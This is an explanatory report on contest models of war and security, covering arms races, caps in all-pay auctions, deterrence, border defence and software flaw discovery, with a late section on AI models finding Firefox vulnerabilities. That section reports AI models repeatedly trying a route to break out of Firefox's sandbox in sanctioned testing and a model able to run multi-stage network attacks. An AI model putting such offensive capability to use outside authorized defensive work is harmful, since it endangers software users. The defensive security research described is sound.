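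The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a version in which two nations fight over an outside prize, again with m = 1. If the prize is worth 400, each spends 100 and has an even chance of winning, however rich the richer nation is. If the poorer nation has only 25 to spend, it spends all of it, the richer nation does best to spend 75, and the poorer nation wins a quarter of the time. The notes point out that the result is less mysterious than it seems, because the model assumes that fighting skill doesn't depend on wealth. If money makes the richer nation's troops twice as effective, and both nations can afford what they want to spend, the richer nation's net gain is about 178 and the poorer nation's is about 44.

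The paradox offers little protection against domination, because the richer side holds back by choice. In the guns-and-butter example, it has 1,000 units and buys 232 guns, since more guns would mean less butter. If it put everything into guns, it would have ten times the poorer side's arms and, at m = 1, a 91 per cent chance of winning an all-out fight. A rich government that wants income would be foolish to do this, but one that wants conquest for its own sake, or fears its neighbour enough, may do it. An effect limit would also restrain that second kind of government.

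### Anarchy and what replaces it

Winners can use what they win in the next fight, which a model of a single contest leaves out. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals with no authority above them can go on holding and defending their own resources indefinitely. He called this condition anarchy, as distinct from chaos, and his examples included the gangs of Chicago under Prohibition and male elephant seals fighting over harems. He found that anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting diminish strongly enough, which means a low m, and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, gives the threshold for m in Hirshleifer's model as one.

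A simplified case shows why the threshold lies there. Two clans share a valley, and each spends the same fraction of its harvest on fighting. Each year's fighting divides the next year's land between them according to the ratio form, so if one clan has r times the other's land this year, it has r^m times as much next year. Suppose the larger clan starts with 60 per cent of the valley. At m = 0.5, its share falls to 55 per cent, then 53, then 51. At m = 1, it stays at 60. At m = 2, it rises to 69, then 84, then 96.

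Diminishing returns can protect a poorer party even without a hard limit, if both sides live off the land they are fighting over. A clan with a silver mine outside the valley could keep paying for extra warriors, and its rival would never catch up.

Even when m is below one, the balance may be delicate. If one clan spends twice the fraction of its harvest on fighting that the other does, the ratio of its land to the other's settles at 2^(m/(1 − m)), which is 2 to 1 at m = 0.5, 8 to 1 at m = 0.75 and 512 to 1 at m = 0.9. The condition on income then matters. At 8 to 1, the poorer clan has a ninth of the valley and spends part of its harvest on fighting, so it may starve, which would end anarchy even though m is below one.

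Hirshleifer named two systems that can replace anarchy. In *amorphy*, nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find, as fish do in the open sea. In *hierarchy*, the parties are no longer equals and someone gives orders. High decisiveness pushes towards hierarchy, because a modest lead compounds until one clan holds nearly the whole valley and no neighbour can resist it, which is dominance in the sense used here.

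How far this applies to states or other organised groups is open to doubt. Hausken modelled each party as a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to one another, and found that production and fighting can coexist stably even when m is above one. A higher m makes the balance easier to upset and lets fewer groups survive side by side, but it no longer causes an abrupt breakdown. Soldiers in real armies also have reasons to hang back, so the threshold of one shouldn't count as a general law. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected more broadly that Hirshleifer's model covers only anarchies that settle disputes by violence, which many do not.

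### Tests in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, describe the design. Subjects met in pairs, some once and some repeatedly, and each divided an endowment between producing and taking. Their combined production set the total income, and their efforts at taking determined how it was split. When the experimenters changed the formula for the split so that taking brought a larger return, subjects produced less. Under some formulas, the gap between the partners' incomes was smaller than the gap between their endowments, as the paradox predicts.

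This is decent evidence that people respond to the model's incentives roughly as the theory says, even if they have never seen the mathematics. It can't show how decisive real wars are, because the experimenters chose the formula. The subjects also risked only a small sum of money, whereas a government that misjudges an opponent may cease to exist. Fear of that could make governments either more cautious or much more heavily armed.

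Later experiments changed the set-up. In a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton, which Duffy and Kim also describe, a defender divided its endowment between production and defence, and an attacker saw this choice before deciding how much to take by force. Attackers took more when the rules made attack more effective relative to defence, again as predicted.

Duffy and Kim ran an experiment in which groups of ten people played thirty rounds. In each round everyone chose to be a producer or a predator, though the roles had neutral labels, and producers decided how much of their time to spend on defence. The theory predicted that about 77 per cent of each group would be predators and that producers would spend about 77 per cent of their time on defence. Groups came fairly close to this, but producers often defended too little, which drew too many people into predation. In a few rounds of one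 session, everyone chose to be a predator and nobody produced anything, which is amorphy in Hirshleifer's sense.

In other sessions, an eleventh player acted as ruler, setting one level of defence for all producers and earning the same as a producer. The theory predicted that rulers would set defence just high enough to make predation unprofitable, and that incomes would be more than four times as high as under anarchy. Groups quickly reached this outcome and predation almost disappeared, although some rulers first tried setting defence much lower, with little success.

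## How much do rivals spend when extra arms stop helping?

Rivals often spend less on arms once extra arms stop helping. But a limit on useful weapons can also make them spend more, because it gives the weaker side a reason to compete.

### Richardson's equations and a ceiling on resources

Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how fast two countries add to their arms. If x and y are the two arsenals, then

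yearly change in x = a₁y − f₁x + g₁

yearly change in y = a₂x − f₂y + g₂

The term with a is *reaction*, the number of units a country adds for each unit its rival holds. The term with f is *fatigue*, how much the expense of the country's own arsenal slows its buildup. The constant g is *grievance*, the amount the country would add out of hostility or ambition even if neither side had any arms.

Suppose both countries have a fatigue coefficient f of 0.5 and a grievance g of 10. If the reaction coefficient a is 0.4 for both, the arsenals settle at 100 units each, where reaction and grievance add 50 units a year and fatigue removes 50. If a is 0.6 and both countries start with 100 units, each adds 20 in the first year and 22 in the next, and the arsenals never settle. In general, the race settles only if the product of the two fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients.

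No country can arm for ever. In 1967 the political scientist William Caspary revised the equations so that a country's response levels off as it approaches the limit of its resources. In a crude version, where growth stops at the limit, the race with a = 0.6 ends at 200 each if neither country can afford more. If one can afford 200 and the other 1,000, the richer one settles at 260, where fatigue balances its reaction to the poorer country's 200.

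This ceiling is a production limit, so all of the richer country's 260 units still count, and its lead of 60 might win a war. An effect limit of 100 units would make that lead worthless, but the equations would not stop either country at 100, because they don't connect arms with what arms achieve. Even if each country reacted only to its rival's useful arms, at most 100 units, each would build 140. A government that could decide how much to build would not pay for the last 40 units, but states in Richardson's models only react automatically, as Fearon (2011) complains in *Arming and Arms Races*.

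### When the higher bidder wins and both sides pay

The lobbying model in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) comes closer to the problem. Two lobbyists want the same prize, such as a government contract. Each gives money to a politician, who keeps both gifts and awards the prize to whoever gave more. Economists call this an all-pay auction. As in an arms race, the loser doesn't get its money back. The model is also the extreme case of decisiveness, since the smallest lead wins for certain.

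Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other. The side that values it more is the stronger one here, but a rich country that hardly misses the money would behave the same way.

If either side settled on a fixed amount, its rival could outspend it by a dollar, so both choose their spending at random. In equilibrium, the stronger side picks an amount between 0 and 50 and spends 25 on average. The weaker side spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, so it averages 12.5. The stronger side wins 75 per cent of the time, and total spending averages 37.5.

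Now suppose the law caps each gift at 24. An even chance of a prize worth 50 is worth 25, so the weaker side will pay 24 for it. The stronger side can no longer outbid it and has to pay 24 as well. Each wins half the time, and total spending rises to 48.

| Cap | Stronger side's chance | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or above 50 | 75% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
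| 40 | 75% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 24 | 50% | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| 18.75 | 50% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A cap above 50 changes nothing because nobody would have bid that much anyway. More surprisingly, any cap between 25 and 50 also leaves the odds and the average spending unchanged. With a cap of 40, bidding the full 40 for an even chance of winning costs the weaker side more than that chance is worth, so it still stays out half the time. Only the pattern of bids changes. Nobody bids between 30 and 40, but the stronger side bids exactly 40 in 40 per cent of cases and the weaker side does so in 20 per cent.

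A cap raises total spending only if it is between 18.75 and 25. Lower caps also give each side an even chance, but they reduce total spending. The stronger side never gains from a cap in this example. Its average gain, after paying for its bid, is 50 without a cap and 26 with a cap of 24, while the weaker side's gain rises only from 0 to 1. Most of the stronger side's loss comes from higher total bidding and from the prize going more often to the side that values it less.

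A cap can also draw in more competitors. Che and Gale explain that without a cap, only the two bidders who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third bidder values it at 48 and a fourth at 46. With a cap of 11, a quarter of the prize is worth more than 11 to each of the four, so they all bid 11 and spend 44 in total, compared with 22 for two bidders under the same cap.

### From a cap on money to a limit on effect

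If arms beyond 24 units have no extra effect, the contest is nearly the same as under a legal cap of 24, because nobody who knows the limit pays for more.

A production limit of 24 has this effect only if it binds both sides. If the weaker side can afford 24 and the stronger side can afford more, the stronger side can always win by spending slightly more than 24. The same kind of calculation then gives it a 94 per cent chance of winning, with total spending of only about 21. If 24 is instead a limit on what both sides can use, the stronger side's chance falls to 50 per cent and total spending more than doubles.

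The games are nearly the same, but they settle ties differently. Che and Gale toss a coin when bids are equal, whereas the defender wins ties in the two-party model. Suppose the weaker side is the defender and the limit is 24. It can make itself completely safe by spending 24, and it does so 76 per cent of the time. This leaves the attacker so little chance of winning that it spends nothing 52 per cent of the time. The attacker wins about 6 per cent of the time, and total spending falls to about 27.

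With a limit of 45, safety costs the defender nearly as much as the prize is worth to it. The attacker still wins only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent without the limit. But the two sides together spend about 55, almost half as much again as they would without the limit.

Total spending is highest when the defender, the weaker side, wins more than half of ties but not all of them. Szech (2015) showed that combining a looser cap with ties that favour the weaker side makes both sides bid the cap and raises their total spending further. In the example, spending peaks with a cap of about 33 and two-thirds of ties going to the weaker side. The two sides then spend about 67 in total, and neither gains anything on average.

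These results depend on a sharp limit. In a 2005 comment on the lobbying paper, Kaplan and Wettstein found that the perverse rise in spending disappears when lobbyists can exceed the cap at a higher cost, for instance by paying a fine or giving less efficiently. Che and Gale summed up the finding in a 2006 reply, writing that a cap has no effect if it changes the cost of lobbying continuously.

On a crowded battlefield, each extra unit often adds less effect than the last. If the thirtieth unit still adds a little, the side that spends more still wins, so the stronger side is back to winning 75 per cent of the time. Total spending also returns to 37.5, but it buys less effect. A gradual limit therefore doesn't help the weaker side in this game, though it would if small leads didn't decide the outcome.

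The rise in spending also depends on how much outspending a rival improves a side's chance of winning. Llorente-Saguer and two colleagues, whose experiment is described below, cite a 2002 result by Fang that a cap doesn't raise total spending when each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If winning is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, they spend about 22 and 11 without a cap. A cap of 20 raises the weaker side's spending to about 11.6 and its chance of winning from 33 to 37 per cent, but total spending falls from 33.3 to 31.6. The jump to 48 is possible, but it depends on decisive contests and sharp limits, so it isn't a general effect of limits.

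War also changes the value of the prize. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, let each side's effort raise or lower what the winner receives. They find that a party with higher costs and a less valuable prize can sometimes end up with more than its opponent. If heavy fighting ruins the city both sides want, the figures above overstate how much they will spend on it.

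### Caps in the laboratory

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested these predictions on 240 people at the University of Bonn. Pairs bid against each other for a prize worth 180 units of play money to one and 60 to the other. Everyone played each role for 20 rounds, and four of the 40 rounds counted for payment. The caps and the rule for ties differed between groups. The averages below come from the last 10 rounds in each role, when players had had time to learn.

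| Cap | Who wins ties | Weaker side's bid, predicted | Weaker side's bid, observed | Total, predicted | Total, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (too high to matter) | Even chance | 10 | 12.4 | 40 | 45.7 |
| 29 | Even chance | 29 | 20.2 | 58 | 45.4 |
| 53 | Even chance | 10 | 17.5 | 40 | 52.8 |
| 53 | Weaker side, 5 times in 6 | 47 | 26.1 | 80.3 | 51.9 |
| 53 | Weaker side, always | 45.2 | 31.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

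The strict cap of 29 raised the weaker side's average bid by more than half. But total spending stayed the same, because the stronger side cut its bid from 33.3 to 25.2, although the theory predicted almost no change. Players in the weaker role also bid zero about 22 per cent of the time, even though bidding the cap would have earned them more on average.

This is good evidence that a limit encourages weaker parties. It is also evidence, though not conclusive, against the prediction that a strict limit raises total spending. With a cap of 29, the theory predicts that everyone will bid the maximum, so bidders' mistakes can only lower the total. The experiment also had only six independent groups for each set of rules.

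The last row is the closest to the case where the defender holds in a tie. The stronger side's average payoff there was 32.5, compared with 106.9 when the cap was too high to matter. The weaker side ended up in a much better position, but total spending was the highest of the five.

### Spending enough to deter

In the auction, neither side sees the other's bid before making its own. But a defender that arms first and visibly may be able to prevent the contest. If the limit is 24 and the defender wins ties, it can buy 24 units, and the attacker's best response is to spend nothing. Without a limit, the defender would have to spend 100 to deter an attacker who values the prize at 100, which is more than the 50 the prize is worth to the defender. An effect limit can make deterrence affordable, although with a limit of 45 the defender would still have to spend 45 to protect a prize it values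 at 50.

An attacker may also stop when another attack would still raise its chance of success but would cost more than it is expected to gain. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, posed around 1951. The defender spends money to make its computer system harder to break into. The attacker sees the result and chooses how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs money and has the same independent chance of success, and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

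In their main illustration, a break-in is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, each attempt costs 1, and a single attempt on an undefended system succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Against no defence, the attacker makes the equivalent of about 1.9 attempts. As the defender spends more, the number of attempts rises to about 3.7, when the defender spends about 2.2, and then falls. When the defender spends about 6.9, each attempt has less than a 10 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain no longer covers the cost and the attacks stop.

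Ebel and Mitra call this amount the *price of deterrence*. Spending it is the defender's best choice here, because leaving the system undefended would mean expected losses of about 9.3. A partial defence is also worse than a full one. If the defender spends 2.2, the attacker makes its greatest effort, and the defender's spending and expected losses together come to about 8.5. With other figures, the defender's best choice can be to spend less than the price of deterrence, or nothing.

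The amount a defender must spend to deter an attacker doesn't depend on the attacker's wealth, so a richer attacker with the same prospects gives up at the same point. But this spending isn't a sufficient defence, since an attacker that didn't care about cost could keep trying until it got in. The amount also rises with the value of a break-in to the attacker. If a break-in were worth 100, deterrence would cost about 74. Ebel and Mitra are tempted to see the same rise and fall in the arms race that preceded the Soviet collapse, but the comparison is loose because their attacker withdraws when attacking becomes a bad investment, while its economy is in no danger.

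States also have to consider that any of them could attack. In Fearon's model, two equal states decide in every period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least θ times the defender's arms. (Fearon writes m for this ratio, but it measures the defensive advantage, not decisiveness.) If conquest is valuable enough and the states are patient enough, both keep building until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none.

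If two states have n units each and one adds another, its attack fails if n + 1 is less than θn. The race therefore stops when each state has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(θ − 1). When θ = 3, each builds one unit. When θ = 1.5, each builds three, because if both had two, a third would give an attacker exactly the ratio it needs. When θ = 1.1, each builds eleven, and this number grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

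Fearon's model has no effect limit, but adding one is easy. If θ is 1.1 and no attacker can use more than 6 units, a defender with 6 units has a defence worth 6.6 and is safe, so both states can stop at 6 units instead of 11. The limit makes this race cheaper because the states are building for safety, and it caps the number of units they need to be safe.

Fearon finds that when one state builds arms faster than the other, both may build steadily at first and then start to gamble. The slower state sometimes saves its money and hopes that the faster one won't use the chance to pull ahead, so war becomes possible late in the race. In a version of the model where battles are less predictable, even two equal states may fight at the start, because they expect the arms needed for a stable peace to cost more than a war.

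### Why a middling advantage can be the most expensive

When defence is strong, states can keep the peace with little military spending. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue that the worst case lies somewhere between strong defence and strong offence. The October 2024 version is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Their model has two identical states that choose their arms, see each other's choice and then decide whether to attack. An attacker with x units beats a defender with y units with probability x/(x + θy), where a higher θ favours the defender, and the loser disappears for good.

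As long as peace holds, a falling θ makes both states poorer, because each needs more arms to deter an attack. If θ falls far enough, the states can't afford enough arms to deter one, and war follows. How much they then spend on arms depends on how much one more unit would improve their chances. If the two are equally armed and θ is 1, adding one per cent to a state's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. If θ is 1/9 instead, the attacker wins 90 per cent of the time, and the same addition raises a state's chance by only about 0.09 points. Who strikes first then matters more than who has the bigger army, so both spend less on arms. In a further version of the model, which treats war as a series of operations, wars also end sooner when attack is easy.

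Welfare, meaning the two states' combined expected payoffs, therefore falls and then partly recovers, but it is still highest when defence is strong. For the recovery to happen, states must care enough about the present that they don't put everything into winning. The losses from war must also be small enough that a certain victory would be worth having, which would not be true of a war between nuclear powers that can both retaliate.

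One historical example is Nazi Germany, whose military spending rose from 1 per cent of national product in 1933 to 20 per cent in 1938. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe cite the historian Adam Tooze's argument that rearmament on this scale made peace harder to sustain. Such cases make the mechanism plausible, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often it operates. Governments have also often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

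The gain at the far end comes from domination, when one state destroys the other and no longer needs an army to guard against it. If a limit on useful weapons prevents conquest, it also prevents this saving, because both states survive and keep paying for defence.

Suppose two countries each have an income of 100, a unit of standing army costs 1 a year, θ is 1.2 and the effect limit is 60. Fifty units offset 60 attacking units, so a country that keeps 50 can never be conquered. The limit therefore caps the spending each country needs at half its income. They can safely spend less only if they watch each other closely. If each would notice and respond before the other had added more than 4 units, 20 units each would be enough, because 20 units offset an attack by 24. If a country could add 10 units unnoticed, both would need the full 50. Without the limit, a country able to add 16 units in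 secret would force its rival to keep 80.

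## Can a defender cover every point of attack?

A country that can be invaded only through one mountain pass knows where an attack will come, but most defenders have to guard many places at once. The attacker can choose among them after the defender has divided up its arms, so a stronger defender can still lose at a badly guarded spot. If the number of places is finite, though, a defender that keeps adding arms may eventually hold them all.

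For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that as both sides invest more, the attacker will benefit first and the defender later. In the two-party model, this pattern appeared at a single pass because the attacker was twice as rich. With many points of attack, it appears even when both sides are equally rich.

### Ten places to break through

Suppose a border has ten crossings, and each side can usefully deploy at most 1 unit of force at each. Let θ be 2, so the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a crossing to break through. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its force evenly. The attacker does best to fill one crossing, then another, until it runs out of troops.

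If each side has 1 unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each crossing, which offsets 0.2 units of attack. The attacker sends its whole unit to one crossing and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 5 units, the defender has half a unit at each crossing, which offsets everything the attacker can fit there.

| Force on each side | Crossings attacked | Force that breaks through | Attack needed to get 1 unit through this defence |
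|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | No attack is enough |

An attacker needs only 1.8 units to get a full unit past a defender with 2. The smaller army can succeed, even though each defender offsets two attackers, because most of the defenders are in the wrong place. Against 4 units, the attacker needs the larger army, and against 4.5 it has to fill all ten crossings.

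In this model, a defender with 5 units is safe from any attacker. A defender with 4 units isn't, but at most 2 attacking units can get through, because even an attacker that fills every crossing gets only 0.2 units through each. As with the two passes, the defender needs more units when there are more crossings, so a poor country with a short border may be able to afford enough units when a richer one with a long border can't.

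The invasion model is one case of a more general one. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the same pattern in any kind of conflict:

- An attack on a point achieves almost nothing once the defender has covered that point as fully as possible.
- With enough investment, the defender would cover every point that fully.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point where its coverage is much better than the defender's.
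- The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails everywhere, but something worthwhile if it succeeds at even one point.

The castle with too little room for archers does not meet the first condition, and a warship's missile defence probably does not meet the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that does not meet one of them may still follow the pattern.

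### Borders in practice

The German plan for invading France in 1940 exploited the point where the Maginot Line ended. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had invested twice as much. But France would also have had to spend the extra money in the right place, and a defender that thinks a crossing is impassable will leave it empty, however many troops it has. The French misjudged how easily an army could get through the Ardennes, a hilly forest north of the line, and the Americans repeated the mistake before the German offensive there in December 1944.

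An attacker can also make the defender believe in crossings that don't exist. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which forced the German army to spread itself along more of the coast. In the model, a defender with 5 units who thinks there are twenty crossings puts only a quarter of a unit at each. Half of every unit sent to a real crossing then gets through. The same 5 units would have stopped the attack if the defender had known the true number of crossings.

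Even with superior numbers on the Normandy beaches, the Allies struggled and took heavy casualties. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have held every beach where they thought a landing plausible, and that with far fewer, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything inland. Nobody can test either claim, but the Allies did gain from German uncertainty about where they would land.

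Soldiers have long discussed this problem as the *force-to-space ratio*, the number of troops per kilometre of front. Before the First World War, European officers calculated how many men per metre would make a line without gaps. In the late 1930s the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart judged that Poland had too few troops for its border and that France had enough. Germany soon overran both. By the 1980s, most estimates of the minimum for a successful defence were around one division per 25 to 30 kilometres.

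Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, disputed that any such minimum existed. The Cold War was ending, and NATO expected to cut its armies in Europe below the supposed minimum. In their theory of invasion, the attacker masses troops at a point the defender hasn't foreseen, and the defender races to move reserves there before the line breaks.

The terrain limits how many troops can take part in the first assault. If both armies shrink, that assault can stay the same size while fewer defenders face it, so low force levels tend to favour the attacker. Biddle and colleagues calculated the result for two equal armies on an 850-kilometre front. They found that the attacker took somewhat more ground as force levels fell, but that the defence did not suddenly collapse at any density. At very low levels the trend reversed, because the attacker had too few troops to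 hold the ground it took.

The curve is shallow partly because the defender can change its tactics. When it has fewer troops, it can hold a larger share of them in reserve and use more of that reserve to counterattack.

A reserve can make up for incomplete coverage at the ten crossings too. Suppose the defender has 4 units and keeps 1 as a reserve that can always move in time. The other 3 units, spread evenly, put 0.3 at each crossing, and the reserve can bring any five crossings up to the 0.5 they need. An attacker with 4 units, who would otherwise have got 0.8 through, now fails. An attacker rich enough to fill all ten crossings still gets 2 units through, the same as without the reserve. A mobile reserve therefore protects a defender against an attacker of equal strength, but full coverage is still necessary against a much richer one.

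Repeated assaults can still wear down a defender who covers every point, as they could at a single pass. Biddle and colleagues add that troops who don't fit into the first assault can guard the flanks of an advance.

Biddle and colleagues tested their theory in a detailed combat simulation, which is weaker evidence than a test against real wars. Their result also supports only part of the simpler model. More troops on both sides helped the defender over most of the range, but the curve was smooth, which gives little reason to expect a threshold, like the 5 units here, at which a border becomes completely safe.

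### A hundred flaws

In software, the points of attack are flaws in a program. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit because the program's makers and users don't know about it. Governments and criminals are believed to stockpile them. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, both sides search the same program, and any flaw the defender finds is useless to the attacker. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the two sides search independently. If each side puts in 10 units of effort, the defender will on average find one of the attacker's 10 flaws, leaving the attacker with 9 it can use.

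| Flaws the defender has found | Unknown flaws left to an attacker with equal effort | Unknown flaws left to an attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 95 | about 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker that puts in as much effort as the defender has the most usable flaws when each side has found half of all the flaws. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort reaches its peak much earlier, when the defender has found 10 flaws and the attacker has found all 100. After that, the attacker has no new flaws to find and loses one each time the defender finds another. By the time the defender has found 90, ten times the effort gives an attacker only one more usable flaw than equal effort would.

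The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. A 2017 RAND study of zero-days supported his premise, though not conclusively. In the model, his conclusion holds at low levels of effort, where a defender who finds 10 flaws spoils only one of the attacker's 10, but it fails for a defender who can find most of the flaws.

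Finding most of the flaws may not be enough, because some attackers need only one. If the defender has repaired 95 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 20 of the 100 at random has about a 68 per cent chance of holding at least one that still works. Programmers can reduce this danger by building software in layers, so that an intruder needs a working flaw in each. With a 68 per cent chance at each of three independent layers, the attacker gets through all three about 31 per cent of the time.

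The last flaws are also likely to be the hardest to find. Suppose both sides search at random and often come across flaws they have already found. Efforts of 100, 300 and 500 on each side leave the attacker with about 23, 5 and 0.7 flaws that the defender hasn't found. The defender still benefits when both sides search more, but it needs five times as much effort as in the simpler model and never reaches complete safety. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that diminishing returns to searching don't change the basic pattern.

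### What AI systems found in Firefox

Automated tools let both sides find more flaws for the same money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, worried that such tools might at first help attackers more than defenders. They also cited security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that defenders would eventually be able to find and fix every flaw in a program.

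SC Media reported that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, found 22 flaws in the web browser Firefox that its developer, Mozilla, fixed in February 2026. Claude found the first within 20 minutes of starting to explore the code. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), Firefox's own security experts later found dozens more.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, found 271 of the flaws, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with AI models.

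SecurityWeek initially doubted that the 271 flaws were serious, because the official advisory credited Claude with only three. Mozilla later explained that it groups internally found flaws under shared entries, and disclosed that it had rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit such a flaw, and most attacks on Firefox need to combine several flaws, so an unknown share of the 180 would have been useful to an attacker.

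The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". A few weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

Rising monthly totals can't show how close Mozilla is to finding every flaw, because better tools would produce them whether the program had 1,000 flaws or 100,000. If a repeat search with the same model found almost nothing, that would be better evidence that few flaws remain. The overlap between independent searches can also be used to estimate the total. If one team finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, with 10 on both lists, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. Its 40 are then probably about a fifth of all the flaws in the program, which puts the total at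 about 200. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to notice the same kinds of flaw.

If a search finds nothing new, that shows only that the defender's own tools can't find any more flaws. An attacker with a better model may find more. Mozilla has some reason for optimism, since it reported that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw discovered so far. But that judgement applied to the models of early 2026, and a later model may find flaws of a different kind.

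Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone repairs it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and many worked long days. Suppose each side finds 90 of 100 flaws, but the defender has time to repair only 40. The attacker then has 54 usable flaws, instead of the 9 it would have if the defender had repaired all 90. A project run by two volunteers could easily be in this position, so Firefox is probably a favourable case for the defence.

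Programmers keep adding flaws too. If they add 20 a month and the defender repairs a tenth of all open flaws each month, the number still open settles at 180. If the defender repairs half each month, it settles at 20, and if nine-tenths, at about 2. The defender can therefore keep the number low but has to keep paying for repairs. Some of the flaws Mozilla repaired were old, including one that had existed for 15 years and another for 20. Mozilla plans to have its AI system check new code as programmers submit it, which would catch some flaws before any attacker could use them.

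The best tools may become available to both sides. The Next Web also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that Mythos can carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. Anthropic had at first restricted Mythos to a handful of organisations, and such a head start makes a large difference in the software model. The attacker holds 5 flaws that still work if the defender has found 90 and the attacker 50, but 45 if those numbers are reversed.

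Shared tools also make it more likely that both sides find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this would help the defender. If each side independently finds 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker is left with 25 that the defender missed, but if 40 of each side's 50 are the same, the attacker is left with only 10. Rescorla's premise that the two sides rarely find the same flaws may become less true as both rely on similar models, though the Firefox figures don't measure this.

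Defenders can also remove many points of attack at once. Security researchers had several times broken out of Firefox's *sandbox*, the walled-off process that handles web pages, by tampering with objects that the rest of the browser relies on. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each case separately. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. A defender short of money may get more from a design change like this than from another search for flaws, because the change also protects against flaws that nobody has found.

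### When attackers learn to get round a defence

A repaired flaw stays repaired, but many other defences lose value as attackers study them. For example, a program that detects malicious software becomes less useful once attackers learn to disguise theirs. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) builds a model around this loss.

In a simple version of the model, the attacker has an even chance of breaking in before either side invests in AI. After that, the chance of a break-in is

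h / (h + 1 + δd)

Here d is the defender's investment, δ is the value of each unit of that investment, and h is the attacker's strength. When the attacker invests, h rises and δ falls. Bono calls the fall in δ the *adversarial discount*.

Suppose that an attacker who invests a units has h = √(1 + a) and δ = 1/(1 + a). If the defender invests 3 units and the attacker none, the chance of a break-in drops from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. If the attacker then also invests 3 units, the chance rises to 53 per cent, slightly above where it started. Without the discount δ, it would have risen only to 33 per cent. With the discount, the defender would have to increase its investment from 3 units to 28 to bring the chance back down to 20 per cent.

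The defence still helps, since with no investment the defender would have faced a 67 per cent chance of a break-in. But defence has lost its early advantage over attack. Bono measures that advantage by comparing how much the next unit of attack and the next unit of defence would change the chance of a break-in. In the example, the attacker's first unit has half the effect of the defender's first unit. Once the defender has invested 1 unit, the attacker's first unit has twice the effect of the defender's next one, because there is now a defence to undermine.

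In this example, an attacker with enough money can overcome any fixed level of defence. In the software model, by contrast, more money stops helping an attacker that has found every flaw. Both results can hold because the software model covers defences that close an opening for good, while Bono's model covers defences that leave it open and try to catch whoever comes through. Most organisations depend on both kinds of defence.

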